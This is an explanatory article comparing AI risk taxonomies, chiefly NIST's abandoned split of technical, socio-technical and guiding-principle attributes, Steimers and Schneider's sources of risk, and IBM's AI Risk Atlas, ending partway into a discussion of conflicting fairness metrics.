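# AI risk taxonomies compared: technical and non-technical categories and the lack of a common standard

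## What an AI risk taxonomy is and what it sorts

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into named categories, often arranged in levels, by a stated rule. Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers have written dozens of them, most since 2020. They use them to decide what to test before releasing a system, what an audit should cover and how to record an accident. Taxonomies differ in their categories and sorting rules, so the same failure can properly belong in several places.

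"Risk" has more than one definition. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing taxonomies led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines it as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence from developing or deploying AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft safety standards, uses the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The first definition suits sorting better because a risk can be categorized before anyone has estimated its probability or severity.

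### One case, from source to harm

Amazon's failed recruitment tool is an example of the risks that a taxonomy sorts. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) retells a Reuters investigation of the tool, which Amazon spent years building to pick the best candidates from a set of résumés. Amazon trained the system on ten years of applications, most of them from men. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women-only colleges. It also favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which apparently appear more often in male engineers' résumés. The team tried to remove these effects, but decided it could not stop the system from discriminating in new ways and reportedly gave up at the start of 2017.

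The lopsided collection of résumés is a *risk source*, a condition that can give rise to harm, alone or together with other conditions. (Some international standards use "hazard" for nearly the same idea.) Marking down the word "women's" is a *mechanism*, the concrete way the risk appears in the system. The *harm* is the damage done to somebody, here a qualified woman who does not get the job. Gipiškis and colleagues note that risk sources lie causally upstream of harms. A source need not lead to a harm, and it is unclear whether this one did. Amazon told reporters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but according to *Incident 37* in the AI Incident Database, the company said only that recruiters never relied on it alone.

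Suppose such a system does turn the woman down. Different taxonomies would classify the case differently, and none would be mistaken. A taxonomy of sources would file it under training data, a taxonomy of mechanisms under the unequal scoring of similar applicants, and a taxonomy of harms under discrimination or lost income. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, likewise classifies the Amazon case under several schemes. One labels it a "specification" failure, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers or operators intended. Another puts it under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. A third, the *GMF* taxonomy (for goals, methods and failures), sorts incidents by their likely technical cause.

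Mixing these levels in one list without saying so causes problems, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, argues that most taxonomies do it. They list "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, although an evaluator has to look for the first in the system, measure the second in its results and recommend a change to the third. The Eticas entry for the hiring case names one risk, worse outcomes for members of protected groups, and lists four mechanisms under it, including the uneven distribution of jobs and credit. This separation is useful but hard to maintain. The passage that calls dataset bias a mechanism also gives "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, and in the Amazon case both refer to the same résumés.

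Authors also use the terms differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use "risk" only for the abstract harm, while Gipiškis and colleagues note that their "risk sources" correspond to "risks" in the MIT database.

### Organising principles

Every taxonomy has an *organising principle*, the question its users ask about each risk to classify it. Most of the disagreement between the schemes compared here comes from which of five such questions they use.

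- **Technical or non-technical:** does the problem lie in the data, model or software, like the skewed résumés, or in law, organisations and society, like an employer where nobody answers for a wrongful rejection?
- **Quality of the system:** which quality that a trustworthy system should have is missing, in this case fairness?
- **Cause:** who or what brought the problem about, on purpose or not, and at what stage?
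- **Harm:** who is worse off, and in what way?
- **Scale:** does the damage stop at the applicants to one company, or does it reach society at large, as it might if most employers screened with the same model?

Sorting by only one of these questions at a time is a reasonable rule, but ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, treats it as a requirement of only some theories of classification. The same is true of the rule that categories must not overlap and must together cover everything. A taxonomy that breaks these rules is still a taxonomy, so it is more useful to ask what its users lose when it does.

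### What makes a classification good

Much of the literature outside AI on what makes a taxonomy useful goes back to Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. Their criteria, as restated in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), are that a taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. A later list, which *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) takes from work in 2023, adds that no object should fall under different concepts within the same dimension and that different coders should classify consistently. For AI risks, the most important tests are whether the categories avoid overlap, whether they cover the field, whether different people apply them alike, and whether their authors can revise them.

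A taxonomy's coverage can only be judged against the field it claims to cover. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares 6,639 incidents with a list of security weaknesses in language models from the software-security organisation OWASP. It treats a biased hiring tool as out of scope because the tool causes harm without being a vulnerability in a language model. This omission is reasonable in a security list but would be a serious defect in a list that claimed to cover AI risk as a whole. Of the 74 documents in the MIT review, 27 leave their scope open by not explicitly defining the type of AI they are about.

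A taxonomy can easily cover every AI risk without overlap if its categories are crude. Sorting risks by whether they could physically injure someone, for example, gives each risk exactly one place, but an employer worried about a hiring tool would learn almost nothing from it. Informative categories have to be more specific, and they tend to follow the headings people already use, such as privacy, discrimination, misinformation and misuse. Because real risks have several features at once, some fit under two headings. Slattery and colleagues give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious use.

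Someone designing a taxonomy can handle a risk that fits two headings in several ways, each with a drawback. Keeping both headings preserves coverage but leaves the overlap. Narrowing the definitions until no risk fits two of them removes the overlap, but borderline cases may then fit nowhere. A tie-breaking rule, such as the MIT team's practice of coding each risk under the single most relevant domain, gives every risk one place, but that place depends on the coder's judgement. The designer can also classify each risk by several separate questions, each with mutually exclusive answers, and combine the answers. Three questions with three possible answers each produce 27 combinations, and a fourth raises the total to 81, which is more than most people can hold in mind.

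Slattery and colleagues find that many existing taxonomies prioritize coverage over clear boundaries between categories, while others are short but leave risks out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open problem whether categories for AI incidents can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. The right level of detail also depends on how the taxonomy will be used. For planning an audit, Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider five broad international principles too few and a scheme with 314 risk types too many, and they settled on 70 subcategories.

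Researchers can measure whether different people apply the categories the same way, though they do not always do so. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, coders independently labelled a random sample of 150. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. One plausible reason is that coders can usually learn from a news story who was hurt, but often have to infer why the software went wrong. A single study of one kind of incident is weak evidence that harms are generally easier to classify than causes.

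The Amazon case shows how such disagreements arise. An automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database applied the MIT scheme for causes, labelling the AI system as the responsible party and the timing as after deployment. A human coder could defend the opposite answer on both points, because the MIT guidance counts choosing poor training data as a human action and defines deployment as use by end users, which Amazon says never happened. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether people outside their team can apply the categories reliably.

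Taxonomies need revision because the technology changes faster than their categories. Sidhu and colleagues imagine a taxonomy based on AI methods and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Yet every revision makes it harder to compare this year's counts with last year's. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each category a permanent identifier. When they broadened "PII leakage" (personally identifiable information) into "sensitive information leakage", they kept the old identifier as a pointer to the new one. Old records therefore remain readable, although counts under the broader category are still not equivalent to counts under the narrower one.

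### One word for two risks, two words for one

Tidy categories do not help much if their names mislead. Names can mislead in two ways, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy (using one word for different things) and the jangle fallacy (using different words for the same thing).

Slattery and colleagues observe that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, or to people's freedom from government surveillance. These risks have little in common beyond the name. An engineer can test for leaks by prompting the model and counting how often it reveals personal data, and can reduce them by cleaning the training data. Surveillance may involve a model that works exactly as intended, so the remedy is more likely to be a legal limit on what the police or a ministry may do with it. A company that reports having "addressed privacy" may be right about leaks,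 while its readers take the phrase to mean surveillance.

Taxonomies can also use different names for the same risk, as they do with leaks of personal information. The AIUC-1 standard has a control headed "Prevent PII leakage", and IBM's risk atlas has an entry for "revealing personal information in output". Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat both as exact matches for their own PII-leakage category, and treat "Unauthorised Data Disclosure", a term from a vocabulary for describing data protection, as a close match. Someone who searches for one phrase will miss the others, and someone who merges the lists without noticing the overlap will count one risk three times. It is probably harder to notice when the same name is used for different risks, since two documents with the same heading appear to agree.

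### Who writes taxonomies, and how many there are

Much of the variation among taxonomies comes from their different uses. Developers need a checklist for design reviews. Regulators have to turn words such as "harm" in a statute into something a company can comply with, and researchers look for gaps in what others have studied. Auditors need categories they can test, which can determine where one category ends and the next begins. At Eticas, auditors split a category if assessing it would take two different methods and merge two categories if they would always test them together, which a lawyer would have no reason to do.

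People who record incidents have different needs, because they start from past events and often know little about the cause. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any one of them across the whole database. They do not think the variety is bad in itself. People can use different taxonomies to answer different questions about the same event. Conflicting legal definitions of an incident do cause friction, however, because a definition determines what a company must report.

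Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) compared earlier taxonomies by purpose and audience in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* and found that most were written for policymakers, developers or other specialists. In their view, these taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases and "mean different things to different people". They wrote theirs for the general public and civil society groups as well, drawing on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues. They revised the definitions wherever volunteers labelled the same case differently.

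The MIT review has the best available count of documents in the field. Its 2026 version includes 74, of which 69 (93%) appeared after 2020. The original search, run in April 2024 and followed by reference checks and expert suggestions, found 43 of them. The team added 22 more by March 2025 and another nine by the end of that year. These additions don't reliably show the rate of publication, since they depend on what other people recommend to the team. Only 25 of the 74 are peer-reviewed articles; most of the rest are preprints and reports.

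The true number is certainly higher, because Slattery and colleagues left out documents in languages other than English and taxonomies that cover a single sector or a single kind of risk. New taxonomies of this narrower kind are still being published. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), for example, proposes 15 categories of risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the workplace. It checked ten established classifications for the same risks and found that only two, both designed for agents, fully represented manipulative behaviour by an agent.

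## The case for separating technical from non-technical risks

The main reason to separate technical from non-technical AI risks is that a list of risks should show who has to do what. An engineer can test a hiring tool like Amazon's by feeding it pairs of résumés that differ only in the word "women's" and recording how far the score drops. But managers, lawyers and legislators have to decide whether an employer should let software rank its applicants at all, and who should answer to a woman the software wrongly turns down, because no such test can settle those questions.

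Three schemes from different fields separate technical from non-technical risks in some form. One comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement. Another comes from Steimers and Schneider, two German researchers who work on preventing accidents at work. The third comes from IBM, which sells AI to companies that must decide whether a system is fit to use.

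### NIST's criterion: control and measurement

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* is a short discussion draft from October 2021, when the institute was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST began with three lists of principles that already had official standing, from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and US Executive Order 13960, which covers the federal government's use of AI. It then sorted the sources of risk into three classes.

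*Technical design attributes* are accuracy, reliability, robustness and security. Designers and developers control them directly and can measure them with standard tests or with tests that may later be automated. To check accuracy, a developer counts false positives and false negatives and compares the model's performance on its training data and on data held back from training. A reliable model's output changes little when its input changes slightly. A robust model works in settings beyond those its training data came from, which a developer can check by measuring errors on new datasets. NIST likens these three qualities to kinds of validity in the social sciences, so the class is roughly about whether the model is a sound instrument. Security means withstanding hostile or unexpected use. NIST concedes that researchers are still developing specific measures for it, so including it in the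 class rests partly on the expectation that they will succeed.

*Socio-technical attributes* are explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. An attribute belongs in this category if a person has to assess it or interpret the assessment. NIST gives the example of drug safety, which experts convened by the US Food and Drug Administration judge against the state of the art and society's expectations. Some of these attributes can still be measured. For example, psychologists can readily use questionnaires to measure how different people interpret a model's output, but people have to fill them in.

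*Guiding principles* are fairness, accountability and transparency. They express what a society values, and NIST holds that nobody can measure them consistently across domains because they depend heavily on context. Cultures differ in what they consider fair and whom they blame when a technology fails.

The classes are connected because experts turn a principle into technical requirements, a process that NIST calls "flow down", and engineers then derive measures from those requirements. A commitment to privacy might become a limit on leaks of personal data, and then a test for such leaks. The split marks the points in this sequence where someone has to make a judgement.

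NIST applied its classes to the three official lists as follows.

| Class | OECD | EU ethics guidelines | US Executive Order 13960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design attributes | Robustness; security | Technical robustness | Purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; secure and resilient |
| Socio-technical attributes | Safety | Safety; privacy; non-discrimination | Safe; understandable |
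| Guiding principles | Traceability to human values; transparency and disclosure; accountability | Human agency and oversight; data governance; transparency; diversity and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; accountability | Lawful and respectful of national values; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; accountable |

The official lists often combine properties that NIST separates. "Technical robustness and safety" is a single principle in the EU guidelines, but NIST counts robustness as technical and safety as socio-technical. NIST splits three of the seven EU principles this way. These splits seem useful because a developer who treats robustness and safety as one item could pass a set of robustness tests and report the principle as met without anyone having asked whether the system was safe enough for its purpose.

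The table also shows that little of what governments ask for falls in the technical class, which includes only half of one principle from the EU list. Some placements are less convincing. For example, the table lists "regularly monitored" among the guiding principles, although monitoring is an activity that engineers can partly automate.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the first full draft, came out in March and kept the three classes with the same members. It still identified technical characteristics by direct control and standard evaluation criteria, while socio-technical characteristics "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". The word "yet" makes the boundary depend on what can currently be measured automatically. If someone invents a trustworthy automatic test for harmful bias, part of bias management presumably becomes technical.

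NIST revised some definitions between the 2021 and March 2022 drafts. It first classed a model as reliable if its output barely reacted to small changes in its input, but later treated this as a sign of robustness. It also replaced the ethics guidelines with the proposed AI Act in its comparison with EU policy. NIST added that a system can satisfy the available fairness measures and still do harm simply by existing, which supports the split quite strongly. However, it dropped the three classes before publishing the final framework in January 2023.

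### Eight sources of risk for safety engineers

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) addresses a more practical problem, the lack of an adequate list of things that might go wrong with AI. Engineers assessing an ordinary machine can use a standard list, such as the one in ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery. Steimers and Schneider work at the research institute for occupational safety of Germany's statutory accident insurance, and manufacturers had begun to build AI into protective devices and into assistance systems that recognise dangerous situations.

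The usual tests for software did not carry over well either. With a conventional program, a tester can try values at the edges of the permitted range and learn a good deal about how it behaves in between. An AI system that interprets camera images faces far too many possible situations for that. Steimers and Schneider therefore set out to list the sources of risk particular to AI, so that an assessor could take each one and estimate how probable and how severe the resulting harm would be. They found eight and put them in two blocks:

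- **Ethical aspects:** fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control.
- **Reliability and robustness:** the complexity of the task and its environment, explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity (how much experience people have with the method).

The blocks come from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Steimers and Schneider dropped "lawful" and kept the other two. The split appeals to safety engineers because the sources in the reliability block directly affect whether a machine injures somebody, and engineers already have ways of dealing with such failures, such as safe failure. For example, a robot working beside people can move its arm to a safe position and ask a human to check if it is very uncertain about what its camera shows.

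A question such as how much of a job to automate has no safe answer. Steimers and Schneider point out that people have to ask how far they should automate a task as well as how far they can. They cite the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Safety is not one of the eight sources of risk in Steimers and Schneider's taxonomy. They regard it as the result of a reliable and robust system, whereas NIST regards it as a judgement by people. Steimers and Schneider also rely on human judgement, because somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable before anyone examines a source of risk. In their view, this decision depends largely on a tacit social consensus. Their example is nuclear power in Germany, where accidents changed public opinion and politicians soon followed. On this account, society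 sets the tolerable level of risk and engineers show whether a machine meets it, which divides technical from non-technical work even though the taxonomy has no "non-technical" category.

The list is better supported by evidence than most taxonomies. Steimers and Schneider drew it from the research literature, compared it with known quality-assurance measures, draft regulation and work on international standards, and then checked it against recent fatal accidents. An assessment based on the list would have covered most of the technical faults that investigators found, but some accidents involved faulty hardware, which Steimers and Schneider had missed and then added. This check supports the coverage of the reliability block, but it provides little evidence that the division into blocks is a good one. Fatal accidents were also unlikely to expose a gap in the ethical block, because harms such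 as breaches of privacy are rarely fatal.

### IBM's category for non-technical risks

IBM uses the label outright. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, describe a catalogue for companies that are thinking of deploying AI, which sorts risks by where they originate. In the version of July 2025, 16 risks originate in the training data, 18 at inference (when the model processes a request) and 21 in the output. Another 18 are non-technical, and 22 are "agentic", meaning that they concern AI agents. That makes 95 in all. The non-technical category has three sub-groups:

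- **Legal compliance (3 risks):** licence terms that restrict the use of a model, uncertainty about who is responsible for it, and unsettled ownership of what it generates.
- **Governance (7):** poor documentation of the data, the model or the wider system; tests that use the wrong measure, the wrong setting or too narrow a range of testers; and failure to define what the model is for.
- **Societal impact (8):** job losses, environmental damage, exploitation of the workers who prepare training data, loss of cultural diversity, plagiarism by students, students who bypass learning, weakened human agency, and failure to involve the communities that a model affects.

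The best argument for a non-technical category may be the entry on exploited workers. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, but only one pays its data labellers properly. No test of the models would reveal the difference, and a taxonomy confined to data, model and output would have no natural place for it.

The agentic category, which IBM added between March and July 2025, makes the line between technical and non-technical risks less clear. "Agentic" refers to a kind of system, while the other headings refer to where a risk begins. Ten of the 22 agentic risks come under governance or societal impact, which are also the names of sub-groups in the non-technical category. Non-technical risks make up 19% of the Atlas if counted by heading, or 29% if these ten are included. IBM seems content with the arrangement, since *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*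 (October 2026) still describes the same five categories.

The catalogue that Bagehorn and colleagues published in March 2025 also labels each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it. Only five of its 18 non-technical risks are specific to generative AI, among them plagiarism and the ownership of generated content. Companies dealt with licences, liability and poor documentation long before language models, so many already employ people who can handle such problems. This is a practical reason for grouping these risks separately from, say, attacks on a model's prompts, which need a newer kind of specialist.

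Bagehorn and colleagues report that many of IBM's customers use the Atlas, often to start a conversation about which risks apply to a planned system. They don't compare it with a catalogue organised differently, so the Atlas's popularity is some evidence that companies want a list, but very little evidence that they need this particular division.

### Owners, tests and metrics

NIST's phrase "direct control" suggests an argument about who should be responsible for a risk. If designers control a risk, a company can write a limit into a system's requirements, assign it to a team and later check whether the team has met it. NIST therefore expects ordinary systems-engineering practice to work for technical risks. A limit on job losses across an economy would not work this way, because the number depends on what thousands of other employers do. If a company assigns that risk to its engineers anyway,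 nobody is likely to act on it.

Separating technical from non-technical risks can also save large companies time. Bagehorn and colleagues note that business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers may all have to approve a system before it goes into use. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* quotes Michael Hind of IBM Research, who values the Atlas as a common vocabulary for risk managers, practitioners and researchers. If the vocabulary also indicates which of them should deal with a risk, they can spend less time discussing it.

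The existing schemes do not fully assign responsibility, however. NIST says who controls the technical attributes but names no owner for the rest. An entry in the Atlas gives a definition, a reason for concern and a category, but leaves the company to decide who is responsible. There are also sensible ways to divide risks other than by whether they fall to engineers. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair et al., 2026), a paper on IBM's software for working with risk taxonomies, contrasts technical risks, which involve the data and the model, with contextual ones, which involve how the model is deployed. This distinction would often separate the firm that builds a model from the firm that uses it, which might make it more useful for contracts and liability.

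The split also helps people choose between testing and deliberation. In announcing the same software, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, said that technical measures cannot address every risk and that some call for more documentation or a conversation with the people concerned. One risk in the Atlas is an evasion attack, in which somebody alters an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. A team can run thousands of these attacks and count how many succeed. Another entry, the failure to involve affected communities, cannot be tested this way, and the remedy is to talk to those communities.

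A company may confuse the two kinds of risk, either by running a benchmark on a question of legitimacy or by holding meetings about something a short test would have answered. The Atlas's governance entries include a harder case, which IBM calls "incorrect risk testing," where a team picks a measure that does not capture the risk it is worried about. Repeating the test, even carefully, will not reveal this mistake. Somebody has to judge whether the measure fits the purpose, and nobody would have that task under a taxonomy made up only of testable risks.

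The last advantage is that technical metrics apply across domains, or are "domain-agnostic" in NIST's term. If a model reading medical scans misses 5 of 50 tumours and a model screening résumés misses 5 of 50 qualified applicants, both have a false negative rate of 10%, and the same code can compute it. An organisation can therefore reuse its skill in measuring error rates across domains. However, the acceptable rate varies. A hospital might find 10% intolerable, while an employer with hundreds of good applicants might not mind it. NIST's March 2022 draft describes the choice of an accuracy threshold as highly dependent on context.

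Fairness is the clearest example of a risk that calculation alone can't settle. Steimers and Schneider list nine measures of fairness, six for groups and three for individuals, and some of them can conflict. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply for jobs, with 60 of the men and 30 of the women qualified, and a screening tool might select exactly the qualified candidates. The tool is fair by equality of opportunity, because qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of selection, but unfair by statistical parity, because it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. To satisfy both measures with these applicants, it would have to select some unqualified candidates or reject some qualified ones.

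Software can compute either figure, but choosing between them requires a view about what employers owe applicants, especially if the gap in qualifications comes from earlier discrimination. NIST opens its account of the socio-technical class with this problem of how to know which technical measure suits a given task. The split between technical and non-technical risks is most persuasive here, as a division between kinds of question. It is harder to defend as a division between topics, because fairness raises both kinds of question.

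### Where each scheme draws the line

The three schemes do sort by topic, and they disagree about several of them.

| Topic | NIST | Steimers and Schneider | IBM's Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Technical | Reliability and robustness | Mainly training data and inference |
| Explainability | Socio-technical | Reliability and robustness | Output and agentic |
| Privacy | Socio-technical | Ethical aspects | Training data, inference, output and agentic |
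| Fairness | Guiding principle | Ethical aspects | Training data, output and agentic |
| Accountability | Guiding principle | Not among the eight sources | Non-technical |

The taxonomies consistently class attacks on a model as technical and accountability as non-technical. They differ on risks that have both a measurable part and a part that depends on people's values.

Privacy is a good example. NIST classes it as socio-technical because an assessor can find out how a system's handling of data might cause problems, but cultures and individuals differ over how serious those problems are. Steimers and Schneider class it as ethical, though most of the remedies they suggest are engineering ones. One is federated learning, in which several computers each train a model on their own data and share only the resulting models, so the data never leave those computers. IBM lists nine privacy risks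 and puts none of them in the non-technical category. It even files people's legal right to have their data deleted under training data, presumably because honouring a request may force a company to retrain its model.

Part of the trouble with explainability is the jingle fallacy, since different sources use the word for different things. NIST uses it to mean how well a user understands the way a model works, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may fail with a patient. Steimers and Schneider focus on the engineer. They see advantages in simpler models, even though these are often less accurate, because nobody can find and repair the faulty part of a model whose decisions are too complex to follow. IBM's entries are mostly about whether anyone can obtain a correct explanation of an output or trace it to the training data. An engineer looking for a fault and a patient trying to understand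 a diagnosis have different needs, and it is reasonable to put those needs in different categories.

A single scheme can also draw the line inconsistently. The overview in NIST's 2021 draft gives privacy as an example of a guiding principle and transparency as an example of how people perceive a system, but the detailed lists that follow swap the two. In the Atlas, Bagehorn and colleagues list poorly documented training data twice, as "lack of training data transparency" under training-data risks and as "lack of data transparency" under non-technical risks. Both entries concern missing records of what the data are and how they were prepared. An engineer and a compliance officer who divided the Atlas by category would therefore both have to look for the same records.

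## The case that the split does not hold

NIST dropped its three classes after ten months, in the second draft of its framework in August 2022. Before writing that draft, NIST asked the public for comments on the March version. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 organisations and individuals who responded, including OpenAI, Mozilla and Germany's federal office for information security.

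Some respondents were content with the classes. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, suggested new entries for two of the three classes, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* calls the approach comprehensive. But software companies, academic researchers and an institute that was building a certification scheme told NIST, for somewhat different reasons, that the classes caused problems.

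### What the commenters objected to

NIST had classed security as technical, and therefore as something designers control directly. But Google's *Request for Information* (2022), the company's comments on the March draft, points out that security often depends on how an organisation deploys a system and how its users behave, as well as on the model's design. A model might resist every attack its developers try and still leak records because a customer has connected it to the wrong database.

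Google also objected to NIST classing interpretability as socio-technical. In industry, the word usually refers to technical methods for working out how a model turns inputs into outputs. NIST could have answered this objection by reclassifying interpretability as technical, but reclassifying security would not have helped, because security has both technical and human parts. Google thought this was true of all the attributes, and that any single label might therefore misdescribe them.

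BSA, a trade association whose members include IBM and Microsoft, questioned the idea of direct control in its comments to NIST. It said developers often control a system's accuracy before anyone uses it, but may lose that control once another company deploys it. For example, a lender might buy a model trained on borrowers across the country and use it only in a farming region. The model's error rate could rise sharply even though nobody had changed the model.

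Microsoft was more worried about how companies would react to the classes. If NIST described accuracy as under developers' control, deployers might conclude that they needn't test it. Developers might likewise ignore anything labelled socio-technical. Microsoft's comments to NIST therefore recommend a single list of risks that every organisation should respond to.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, thought that almost every aspect of an AI system has a socio-technical component, because AI interacts with society. ITI (2022) suggested that NIST at least map the overlaps between the classes. It also noticed that the framework hardly used them, since apart from a brief instruction to consider all three, the steps for managing risk did not depend on them. If this is right, the classes caused confusion and brought little benefit.

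Of the objections, the Responsible AI Institute's (2022) drew on the most practical experience. The institute had been building its own evaluation of AI systems, partly automated and partly based on reviewing an organisation's processes, and found that sorting characteristics into the three classes was harder than it looked. Safety, for instance, seems a good guiding principle, but an assessor can also test whether a system follows safety standards. In separate line-by-line notes, the institute rejected the idea that statistical tests suit only technical characteristics and process reviews only socio-technical ones. Unlike NIST, it would have put the management of bias in the technical part of the framework.

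Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most general argument. According to the March draft, people must use judgement to choose the metrics and thresholds for socio-technical characteristics. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) replied in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that this is true to some degree of every characteristic, so "all three categories are socio-technical". They asked NIST to at least add a note saying so, and suggested that the categories might not be helpful.

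Some of these commenters had a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft and many of BSA's members sell AI to other businesses, and customers or courts might be more likely to hold developers responsible for risks defined as under their direct control. A single list spreads the responsibility more widely. This is a reason to be cautious about the companies' support for one list, but it does not make their examples wrong. The Berkeley researchers had no obvious commercial stake and reached much the same conclusion.

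### One list instead of three classes

NIST's draft of 18 August 2022 puts every characteristic in one list, with no classes. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), has the same arrangement.

The wording of the two drafts shows how far NIST changed its mind. In March it used the sentence about human judgement to set socio-technical characteristics apart, having just explained that, "unlike technical characteristics", they need significant human input. In August it applied almost the same sentence to the whole list. It also extended to every characteristic, including accuracy and security, its remark that socio-technical factors are inextricably tied to human social and organisational behaviour.

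NIST also revised some definitions. In March, it defined accuracy as the degree to which a model had captured a relationship in its training data. The August draft added that measures of accuracy should cover how well people and the AI perform together, and that safe operation depends partly on responsible decisions by deployers and users.

Comments probably caused much of this change. NIST wrote that the new draft incorporated feedback, and some passages closely follow Microsoft's suggestions. Microsoft had asked NIST to explain that risks emerge from the interplay between technical decisions and decisions about how people use a system, who operates it and the social context around it, and the August draft includes a sentence with nearly the same list. In another letter that September, Microsoft (2022) welcomed how NIST had used feedback on this subject.

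In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five of the original six researchers also commended NIST for removing the "previous, confusing split" and for confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement. They put this first in their list of improvements.

NIST kept part of the distinction. The August draft still singles out bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy as directly connected to human behaviour and the workings of society, which suggests that some characteristics are more social than others. The single list also has overlaps. In a revised comparison with Executive Order 13960, NIST matches "regularly monitored" both to validity and reliability and to transparency and accountability, so users still have to look for monitoring in two places, even though NIST no longer had to decide whether it was technical. NIST also matches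 respect for the nation's values to three entries.

### The judgement behind a measurement

Most of the objections rest on a claim about measurement. Computing a metric may be purely technical, but somebody first has to decide what to measure, what result is good enough and whose errors matter most.

Avanade, a consulting firm, gave NIST an example in its notes on the March draft. A company worries that its customer service chatbot will anger people, so it counts how many customers a day ask for a human instead and starts a review if the number reaches 20. Software can do the counting, but the company chose to treat these requests as a sign of anger, even though some angry customers will just leave. It also chose 20 as the threshold rather than 5 or 100. Because it counts only the total, it may not notice if most of the requests come from customers writing in their second language.

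*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), one of the main academic statements of this view, describes several "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they try to make an algorithm fair without considering the people around it. One is to draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. For example, a court may use software to score how likely defendants are to reoffend, but a judge can ignore the scores or follow them for only some defendants, so even perfectly fair scores would not guarantee fair decisions. Another trap is to assume that a solution designed for one setting will work in a different one.

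This second trap is a problem for one advantage NIST saw in technical metrics, that they apply across domains. A metric that anyone can calculate may still be the wrong one to use. A hospital may care most about how many tumours doctors miss after seeing the software's advice, which can't be worked out from the software's error rate alone. Microsoft made a similar point to NIST, citing research on medical imaging. It noted that the design of displays and workflows can change how much AI advice influences people, so testing the model alone may not reflect its accuracy in use.

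One weakness of the argument is that it applies to nearly all engineering. People use judgement to decide how much weight a bridge should be able to carry, but few would conclude that the strength of steel is a social matter. If every characteristic of AI is socio-technical, the word doesn't help to sort them. People also dispute some of these judgements more than others. Engineers could probably agree fairly quickly on how to test whether a model gives the same answer to the same question twice, but they would take much longer to agree on what makes a hiring tool fair. So the argument seems to count against a firm boundary between classes, but not against the more modest idea that some characteristics involve more contested judgements than others.

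The boundary can also move. Mehdi Dadfarnia, an individual commenter, told NIST that the distinction might not be clear-cut because researchers were developing and automating metrics for some supposedly socio-technical issues. A category defined by what nobody can automate today is therefore a poor basis for dividing a company's responsibilities over the long term.

### Error rates that cannot all be equal

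Fairness provides a mathematical example of a value choice inside a measurable attribute. Chouldechova (2017) published the result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It concerns four quantities, each calculated separately for every group of defendants:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group who would reoffend.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** among people who would reoffend, the share whom the software fails to flag as high-risk.
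- **False positive rate (FPR):** among people who would not reoffend, the share whom it wrongly flags.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision:** among the people it flags, the share who would reoffend.

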